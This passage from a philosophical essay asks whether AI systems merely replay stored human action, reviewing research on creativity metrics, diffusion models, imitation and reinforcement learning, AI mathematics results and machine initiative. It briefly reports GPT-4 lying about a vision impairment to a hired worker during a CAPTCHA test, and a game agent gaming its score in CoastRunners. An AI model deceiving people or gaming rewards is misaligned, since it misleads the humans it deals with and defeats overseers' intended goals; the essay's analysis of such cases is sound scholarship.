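Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, tried to measure how much of a text can be rebuilt from existing snippets. They had several models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, continue novels, poems and speeches from a human opening, and compared the results with the work of professional writers. For each text, they counted the words that weren't part of any sequence of at least a given length that also appeared in a collection of 900 million web documents. They repeated the count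 for different lengths and added up the results to get a "Creativity Index". On average, the human writers scored 66.2 per cent higher than the models. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made almost no difference to its score.

In a separate test on fiction, they searched for the 50 documents that together matched as much of a text as possible, counting close paraphrases as well as exact matches of five words or more. These documents left 32.8 per cent of the models' words unmatched, compared with 56.6 per cent of the professional writers' words. The models' prose was therefore easier to rebuild from existing text, but 50 documents also covered more than two fifths of the professionals' words. Scores on the same index also differ between human authors. *The Hunger Games* scores 35.4 per cent higher than *Twilight*, so a lower score does not show that a text had no author.

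Lu and colleagues also compared models before and after training on people's ratings, and found that this training lowered the index for exact matches by 30.1 per cent on average. Part of the sameness in chatbot prose therefore seems to come more from what raters liked than from the text the models first learned to imitate.

These findings are two years old and concern models that have since been replaced. Later work has also questioned the measure they used. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares the novelty of word strings with readers' judgements of which expressions are creative, and argues for going beyond word-string novelty when measuring creativity. A random string of words, for example, would score very high on the Creativity Index without being creative. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings instead, to test whether the information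 in an output was present anywhere in the training text, even in different words. This is more relevant to the replay argument, because a letter made up entirely of common phrases could still report a fault that nobody had reported before.

### Pictures made of patches

The best evidence for recombination comes from image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new one by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out that a model that learned this task perfectly from a finite set of pictures would turn any starting noise into one of those pictures, just as the perfect minimiser recites its training text. Any originality must therefore come from learning the task imperfectly.

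Kamb and Ganguli traced the shortfall in simple image networks to two features of the design. At each step, the network cleans up a pixel using only the pixels near it, and it treats a patch in much the same way wherever it lies in the picture. Different parts of a new picture can therefore drift towards different training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of just two images, one all black and one all white. A model that learned this set perfectly could produce only those two images, but one that uses three-by-three-pixel squares produces a vast number of black-and-white patterns, in which the only rule is that the middle pixel of each square has the colour of the majority.

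They then calculated from the training pictures what image a given patch of noise should produce, and compared it with what trained networks made from the same noise. On four sets of small pictures, including handwritten digits and faces, the median agreement was between 0.94 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which occur because one part of a picture can start forming a leg without any information about how many legs have formed in other parts.

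The recombining version of the replay premise would be well supported if every machine worked like this, but the agreement fell to 0.77 for a network with attention, a component that relates distant parts of a picture to each other and is central to language models. The theory still did much better than the assumption that the network only copies, which scored 0.48. In many cases, the network with attention seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, and the theory doesn't explain how. No comparable calculation exists for a large language model.

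### Learning a procedure from many documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that had influenced particular answers from language models. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but doing that millions of times is impractical. They instead estimated how much the probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more or less in training. They did this for 5 million training documents and two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

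For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the mathematical problems, the researchers found the answer there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Missing data does not explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems they found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained steps of the solution but had little influence.

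The influential documents mostly showed how to do that kind of problem. When a model had to find the slope of a line through two points, the documents included JavaScript that computes slopes and a textbook question about the formula. The same documents also tended to influence other slope problems with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than looking up answers.

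The researchers acknowledge that their evidence has limits. They examined only a sample of the training data, so the decisive documents could lie outside it, although they think this unlikely for such elementary sums. They also left out the later training on sample conversations, and tested nothing harder than school mathematics. Later work supports the idea that training can instil procedures in a model. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models first learn from sequences generated by simple algorithms, they develop internal structures that later help them with algorithmic tasks. People wrote those algorithms but none of the individual sequences, so "stored human action" is already a loose description of that training data.

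Applying a learned procedure to new inputs is hard to describe as replay. If a model has learned from a few hundred web pages how to find a slope, and someone gives it two points that appear on none of them, its answer is not copied from any page. This could still be called recombining an old formula with new numbers, but that description fits every calculation.

### How an imitator can beat its sources

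A model that only reproduced what its sources did should not be able to outperform all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to a certain level. The models received the moves as text, without the board or the rules. The researchers estimated the models' ratings from 300 games against a chess program. A model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at roughly 1,500.

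The explanation lies in how the program picks a move. A perfect imitator of $k$ players gives a move $y$ in position $x$ the average of the probabilities with which the players would choose it:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes that move. If the program draws moves in these proportions, it plays as if a player were picked at random from the crowd for each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that its average result then can't beat the best player's. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the model's probabilities. Near zero, the program almost always takes the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players. The improvement appeared only at low temperatures.

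Suppose three players choose between two moves by majority vote, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right one. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any single player. With eleven such players, it is right about 75 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, however, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, no matter how many players there are.

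This probably explains why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't outperform them. Weak players blunder in many different ways, so their blunders cancel out, whereas better players' choices are more alike. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger group's moves, as this explanation requires.

With more than two options, voting can do even better, because the wrong votes are split among several answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom had only 20 per cent of the facts right. A model trained on the experts' writings answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. The correct answer was usually the most common one, even though most experts got it wrong.

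Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can surpass its sources. If experts write mostly about what they know, a model can learn to follow lawyers on law and cryptographers on codes. A model can also combine facts that no single source had. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on both experts' writing may be able to say where the company's founder was born, which neither expert could. The second way is more relevant to the seed shop, since a diagnosis may require one programmer's knowledge of servers and another's knowledge of postage software.

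The chess result proves that an imitator's output can be better than anything its sources produced, but not that the model began anything. The model produced a move because it was its turn in a game the researchers had set up, and it did not choose whether to play chess. Similarly, an election can pick a better mayor than most voters would have picked alone, but this doesn't make the vote count a participant in politics. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

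The comparison with an election is incomplete, however. By about the fifteenth move, most games have reached a position that occurs nowhere in the records, so no player has voted on what to do there. The model has to extend the pattern of earlier choices to the new position, which makes "replay" an odd description of what it does. Zhang and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that every player has a view on every position.

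### Which kind of replay the measurements support

Copying fully explains some outputs and partly explains most. In the letter to the maintainer, it might explain the greeting and the thanks. Recombining describes the simple image generators very well and much chatbot prose fairly well. It would also describe how the letter sets out the fault, if thousands of reports set out faults in that order. But it describes the diagnosis poorly, because linking that night's error to that evening's update is more like finding the slope between two new points than like arranging old phrases.

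Inheritance has much broader support. Kamb and Ganguli could calculate new pictures from old ones, Ruis and colleagues could trace a method to the pages that taught it, and the chess models' success depended on how varied their sources' mistakes were. For systems trained by imitation, it is hard to doubt that what they tend to do comes from their training data. (Learning from scored attempts is a different matter.)

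But inheritance supports only the storage premise. If the replay premise means that everything in the output was already in some source, the measurements count against it, because no player in the 1,000-rated group could play at 1,500 and no training picture had three-legged trousers.

People supplied the additions too, as a defender can point out, since engineers designed the networks to look at small patches and somebody set the temperature. But they supplied a mechanism without knowing which move or picture would come out of it. Comparing outputs with training data can't show whether the results are the system's behaviour or that of the people who built it.

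## What changes when a system learns from the results of its own behaviour

The studies of copying and recombination mostly looked at systems that had learned from records of what people did. A system can also learn from the results of its own attempts, and then part of what shapes it is something no human did. Engineers had a practical reason to care about this difference long before it mattered to the replay argument, because a program that has only learned to copy often goes wrong once its own output starts to affect the situations it faces next.

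### Why a copier drifts off course

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings hardly ever show what to do at the edge of the road. The program matches the driver almost perfectly in the middle of the lane, but sooner or later it makes a small mistake and the car drifts towards the edge, where the program has few examples to go by. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything in the recordings.

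Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the program departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations that the expert got into. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The total cost $J$ of the copier $\hat\pi$ can then exceed that of the expert $\pi^*$ by up to $T^2\epsilon$:

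$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 100 steps, the limit on the extra loss is 100² × 0.001 = 10. The number of steps is squared because a longer task has both more chances of a mistake and more later steps for a mistake to spoil. In the simplest bad case, every step from the first mistake onwards adds 1 to the loss. About 90 per cent of runs contain no mistake, but the others lose roughly half their steps, so the average loss over all runs is about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average to about 18.8, nearly four times as much.

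Ross and colleagues' remedy, a method called DAgger, runs the program, records the situations it gets into, and asks the expert what they would have done in each. It adds those answers to the training data, retrains the program, and repeats the cycle. If the program's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong choice can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When $u$ is 1, the limit for the same 100 steps is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the copier's.

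This only helps if mistakes are repairable. If the seed-shop agent deleted the order records at its third step, no expert could repair the damage at the fourth. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases $u$ can grow with the length of the task and the advantage disappears. Later theory has also narrowed the gap by improving the guarantees for copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses copiers that minimise the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and finds that under some conditions their shortfall need not grow with the square of the task's length, which is the worst case.

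DAgger is still imitation, since the expert supplies every correct answer, but the learner's own behaviour determines which situations the expert has to respond to. If the learner drives into a ditch, the expert has to show it how to get out. A recording of the expert driving well could not contain that advice, because the expert never drove into a ditch.

### When a model takes its own output for evidence

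Imitation can also fail for a reason other than missing examples. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, which was always the prize. The records don't include what the expert knew.

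The model's predictions are correct when the expert chooses. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert knew where the prize was. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it picks box 1 and treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty. The real chance is only 1/2, because a random choice is not evidence of where the prize is.

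Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The cure is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, meaning something that the model set and did not find out. In the notation of causal reasoning, $do(a)$ marks a choice $a$ that somebody imposed from outside the process that normally produces it. Let $\theta$ be the position of the prize. Then

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + 0\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

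The model can still treat what it finds in the box as evidence. If a frog jumps out of box 1, the prize must be in box 2. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". To follow this rule, a model needs some understanding of cause and effect, which records of behaviour alone may not provide. The problem is smaller when the model can observe most of what the expert knew.

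The seed-shop agent runs the same risk, because its earlier notes sit in the same text as the error log. In the fault reports it learned from, a sentence like "the postage software is causing this" usually came from somebody who had checked. If the agent outputs that sentence as a guess and then continues as a careful programmer's report would, it treats an untested guess as a finding. Restoring the older version, by contrast, had an actual effect, since the shop then took orders again.

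So a perfect record of someone acting is not enough to teach a system how to act, because a system that acts has to treat its own actions differently from anyone else's. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the senses. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. But the requirement is modest. Engineers who build ordinary controllers meet it automatically, because they keep the controller outside the statistical model of what it controls, and few people conclude from this that a heating controller can act.

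### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning puts effects at the centre of training. Suppose a model that is practising program repair makes eight attempts at one exercise, and two of them pass the automatic test. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The training program then changes the weights in proportion to

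$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the exercise, $y_i$ is attempt number $i$, $R_i$ is its score and $\bar R$ is the average. The last part, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, is the direction in which to shift the weights $\theta$ to make that attempt more probable. The successes become more likely and the failures less so. The changed model then makes the next round of attempts, and the process repeats over many exercises. (The methods that companies use add refinements to this simple version.)

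Imitation learning always makes recorded text more probable, and gives all of it full weight. When a system learns from the results of its own behaviour, it trains on text it produced itself, weighted by how that text turned out.

Language models start this kind of practice after learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes the two influences hard to separate. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Öhman sets aside, avoids this problem because it learned from no human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its network began with random weights, and for any board position it produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program explored about 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and then favoured the moves it had explored most.

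At the end of each game, the rules of Go determined the winner. The training program then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to what the search had favoured and its estimate of the winner was closer to the actual result. The improved network made later searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

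Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the games of strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but played Go worse. The self-taught program found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that they didn't. When it played one of those variations, it was not replaying past human action, because no human had played that variation before.

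### Whose history structured the behaviour

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a piece of behaviour now, and a structuring cause sets up the system so that the trigger has that result. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The button rings a bell instead of turning on the porch light because an electrician wired it that way. In the seed shop, the error log triggered the letter, and training had structured the system so that a log like that could lead to a letter.

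The replay argument is about structuring causes, but it can't rest merely on the existence of one, because any behaviour that depends on a disposition has one. Dretske thought the kind of history behind the disposition was what mattered. A doorbell works as it does because an electrician wanted it to. A rat that has learned to press a lever when it hears a tone has a different kind of history. A state in its brain registers the tone, and that state came to control the pressing because it registers the tone and because pressing at that moment had brought food. An experimenter arranged this, but the arrangement worked only through what happened when that particular rat pressed the lever. According to Dretske, this kind of learning lets the content of an inner state help explain what an animal does, so the explanation includes the animal's own reasons and not just its designer's.

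Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks that Dretske's criteria are too easy to meet. Both reinforcement learners and systems that learn from correct examples would meet them, because both come to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Butlin wants to defend the field's habit of calling only the reinforcement learners agents. He argues that their training responds to an output's instrumental value, meaning how useful it is for what comes later. According to Butlin, these systems use the effects of their outputs on their later inputs to do well over a whole episode.

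A program that labels X-rays gets the same next image however it labelled the last one. In Go, each move changes the position the program must play from next, and a sacrifice is worth making only because of what it allows later. Butlin (2023) holds that reinforcement learners have a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. AlphaGo Zero searches ahead before every move, using the rules of Go as its model.

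Whether a language model trained by reinforcement learning meets Butlin's condition depends on the training exercises. If people rate single replies, the next exercise doesn't depend on the last reply, and the model is in much the same position as the X-ray program. But an exercise can also be a whole repair job, in which the model opens a log, changes a file and runs a test. Opening the log then improves the score only through the later steps it makes possible. The seed-shop agent would meet the condition to the extent that its training included these longer exercises.

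Conditions about history also imply that two systems can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy AlphaGo Zero's moves until the two play identically. The copy learned from correct examples, so on Butlin's account only the original would be an agent, though nobody could tell them apart by watching their games. One can accept this, as people accept that a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money. But anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will see it as evidence against the condition. This is a real problem for both Butlin's account and the replay argument, since both make agency depend on where a system's dispositions came from.

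### The reply that people chose the score

A defender of the replay argument can point out that people invented Go, wrote the scoring procedure, designed the network and the search, and paid for the computers. Training made the program better at winning only because people chose to reward wins. For a language model, people also pick the exercises, write the tests and decide when training stops. If "what humans did earlier" covers all this, the storage premise holds for AlphaGo Zero too.

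The premise that the system stores human action does hold, but only in a form that no longer shows that the system replays that action. AlphaGo Zero's engineers gave it a standard for judging games and a method for improving, but they didn't supply the games. Similarly, a newspaper that offers a prize for solving a puzzle determines what counts as a solution, but the reader who solves it has still done something the newspaper didn't. A defender of the premise can count the choice of how to score games as stored human action. But choosing how to score a game of Go is a different act from playing one, so the defender can no longer claim that the system's play is a rerun of the stored action.

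The difference between choosing a score and choosing the behaviour that earns it is clearest when the score is a bad one. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players. The researchers chose the score, but they had neither driven in circles themselves nor wanted the program to.

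The defender has a point about aims, because neither program chose what to maximise. Whether a system can act towards a goal that someone else set is a separate question, and so is who set the seed-shop agent's goal that night.

### New abilities, or old ones made more likely

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so all its skill came from practice. A language model may already solve a problem on rare attempts before it starts practice in which its answers are scored. Researchers disagree about whether this practice gives it new abilities or only brings out ones it learned from human text.

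To investigate this, they count how often a model succeeds when it has several attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually seem unable to solve it if tested once. With 100 attempts, however, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If training then raises the chance per attempt to 50 per cent, the model will seem to have learned to solve the problem, although it could already do so with enough tries.

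Training can raise the single-attempt score while shrinking the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability $p$ = 0.02 per attempt, and training raises $p$ to 0.5 for the first and lowers it to 0 for the second. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 2 to 25 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 87 to 50 per cent.

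In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had practised on automatically scored mathematics and programming problems. The practised models did better when allowed few attempts at a problem, but the base models did better when allowed many. The range of problems the practised models could solve often narrowed as practice went on. The researchers also found that the practised models' solutions were already among those the base models were liable to produce. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results.

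In the same study, distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning. Since distillation is a form of imitation, this finding counts against the idea that a language model stops drawing on others and starts contributing something itself when it is trained with reinforcement learning.

Researchers at Nvidia came to the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon, so they trained a small model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June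 2026) argues the same for training with a curriculum, which introduces exercises in a planned order.

Both results could be right, because practice can only strengthen a success that occurs. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, the chance of even one success is below 0.1 per cent, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. If easier exercises first raise the model's chances to 2 per cent, eight attempts will include at least one success about 15 per cent of the time, which is often enough for practice to help. Short training on a fixed set of problems would then mostly make existing abilities more reliable, while longer or better-ordered training could build on its own earlier results.

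The claim that the solutions were "already" in the base model is also ambiguous. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of tokens, so in the weakest sense it already contains every proof anyone will ever write. The finding by Yue and colleagues is informative because the base models reached their solutions within a feasible number of attempts. But a solution that turns up once in fifty tries needn't be a copy of anything. If practice only made it common, the ability may have come from human text, but the model still came to use it reliably because it had worked. So even on the pessimistic reading, the model's own attempts are part of the structuring cause.

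### Results that no human had produced

A system can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet, so unsolved problems make a stricter test than exercises with known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, settled two of the 68 (3 per cent).

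The proofs may well combine methods from the literature, but they can't be copies of earlier proofs. The test described on Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each system one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The systems had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October had training data from after June 2026, when all the problems were still unsolved.

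How the systems worked matters as much as the novelty. During an attempt, a system can submit a proof, read the checker's error messages and try again until its money or time runs out. Its weights don't change, but the text it works from comes to include the results of its own failures. People wrote the checker, but the information that a particular lemma fails at a particular line exists only because the system tried it. The seed-shop agent was in a similar position when the fault came back after it had restarted the server. This is a better objection to the replay premise than any count of unfamiliar phrases, because what the system does next depends on the results of its own behaviour.

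A score of 3 per cent is low, but it may understate the systems' mathematical ability because, as Epoch AI notes, writing a proof in Lean adds to the work of finding it. By 29 October, humans or machines had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Many of these solutions came at once, as part of a much larger release by OpenAI.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and thought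 seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a proof checked in Lean.

About 42 per cent of the main results in the whole release have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in those that nobody has formalised. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions seem too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

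Even with these doubts, it would be unreasonable to call all the results copies, because the Lean-checked portion alone contains many theorems that nobody had proved before. But OpenAI has published neither the model's name nor its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability to prove them came from imitation and how much from scored practice.

Lean also cannot show where the ideas in a proof came from, even if the proof is flawless. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied this.

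A further problem is that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. It released the output for two of them but is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the framework of modern physics, while a committee of five physicists examines it. That proof is not evidence until others can read it.

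The hardest case to judge comes from biology. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), researchers told about 950 Claude agents to search public databases for interesting, uncharacterised examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, the agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed some 3,500 candidates down to 20.

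One agent flagged a pattern of repeating DNA beside one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the arrangement around it. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does. The work had not gone through peer review.

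Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told CNN that his own unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had also worked with Claude for the past three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes. These details appear in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

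If Claude was trained on Mestre's drafts, its agents' finding would be an almost literal replay of a living scientist's work under another name. If it wasn't, the agents found the pattern without him, though he may still have been first. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the one who has them from ideas that are new in history, and the replay premise concerns only the former, since nobody can replay a result they never had access to. The resemblance between the two findings doesn't show that the agents drew on the drafts. Mestre says his group analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found, and two careful searches of the same data could well turn up the same pattern. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. A search of Claude's training data for the drafts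 could show whether it had, but only Anthropic can run one.

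## Who starts the machine's behaviour, and whose act it is

People chose the problems that OpenAI's mathematics model solved, and people sent Claude's agents into the enzyme databases. However original the results were, people had started both systems and told them what to look for. Some philosophers base their doubts about machine agency mainly on this, and much less on training data, since a machine could produce things that no human ever made and still never start anything itself.

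### Four kinds of initiative

"Starting something" can mean four things for a system: starting to run, choosing the means to an aim, choosing sub-goals along the way, or setting the final end that everything else serves. A night watchman whose shift begins at ten hasn't decided when to start or which building to guard, but he does decide which door to check first, and he may decide on his own to board up a broken window if he finds one.

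The table compares an ordinary chatbot, an agent that sorts a firm's invoices at six every morning, and the seed-shop agent.

| | Chatbot | Invoice agent | Seed-shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts running | When a user sends a message | When a timer that somebody set goes off | When the owner starts it; a loop then keeps it running all night |
| Chooses means | Its wording, perhaps a tool | Which invoices to open, and in what order | Which logs to read, whether to restart or restore |
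| Chooses sub-goals | Few, within a single reply | Some, such as tracing a missing order number | Finding the cause of the fault |
| Sets final ends | No | No | Doubtful; it depends on the letter |

Rehak (2025) writes in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that engineers who called a machine autonomous originally meant only that it was more flexible than a conveyor belt in how it reached its goals, while the goals and rules still came from outside. The seed-shop agent was autonomous in this sense when it gave up on restarting the server and looked for another cause.

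The letter to the maintainer is harder to classify. It may have served the owner's goal, since a corrected version of the postage software would make the next night less likely to go wrong. Or the agent may have a standing tendency to help people whose software is broken, which would be a goal nobody gave it that night. One could test this by rerunning the same night, except that the shop has already stopped using the software for good. If the agent still writes to the maintainer, it isn't doing so to help the shop.

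### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) begins with an experiment in which testers from the Alignment Research Center had GPT-4 get past a CAPTCHA by hiring a human worker online. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had suggested hiring the worker and had prompted the model to reason about its answer, but nobody had told it to lie. This raises the question of whether the lie was the machine's action.

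Calderonio answers with a thought experiment about a fully automated car factory where a person has to press a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots change the design and make a substitute from other parts. The car works but doesn't match the blueprint. Calderonio accepts that the person at the button could neither foresee nor control this, but he denies that the robots decided to adapt, because their program provided for adaptation from the beginning. He argues that even a factory that could build any object would need somebody to press the button and name the object, so the button both activates the system and gives it a purpose.

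One objection is that people respond to triggers too. Calderonio replies that even a daily alarm clock is not a start button, because the sleeper can choose to stay in bed. An organism also does things without any trigger, whereas a program does nothing until it receives an input, and it can't object to that input.

This reply changes the subject from who starts to who can refuse. A conscript marches because somebody ordered him to, but he can also desert. If the ability to refuse is what matters, it doesn't matter who presses the button, and we should ask whether AI systems ever decline to do things. Chatbots do so every day. Calderonio anticipates this too, and says that a program's refusal carries out the will of the programmer who wrote the conditions for refusing. That's convincing for a program whose code specifies when to refuse, but nobody writes such code for each thing a language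 model turns down. The model's tendency to refuse comes from training, so the reply depends on the storage premise, and the fact that a person presses the button adds no support.

Calderonio also argues that parents lose control of a child as it grows up, whereas a machine needs activation and input however capable it becomes. The factory example makes this need look more important than it is, because the factory needs a button press for every car. The seed-shop agent needed one press for the whole night, and nothing technical rules out one press for ten years. The press explains why there is any behaviour at all, but very little about why the agent suspected the postage software.

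Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, makes a better argument, based on who supplies a system's goal rather than who starts it. She accepts that AI systems have minimal agency, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and do something in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. But for AI, people supply the goal. Her example is software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. The software's workings don't fully explain why it errs in that direction, but its designers' aim of getting people to seek help does.

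Popa allows that a system can set its own goals, but regards them as sub-goals of the purpose it was designed for. By contrast, no designer chose an animal's goals of survival and reproduction. She argues that if scientists built artificial organisms that could reproduce, we would still explain the offspring by the aims of the research project.

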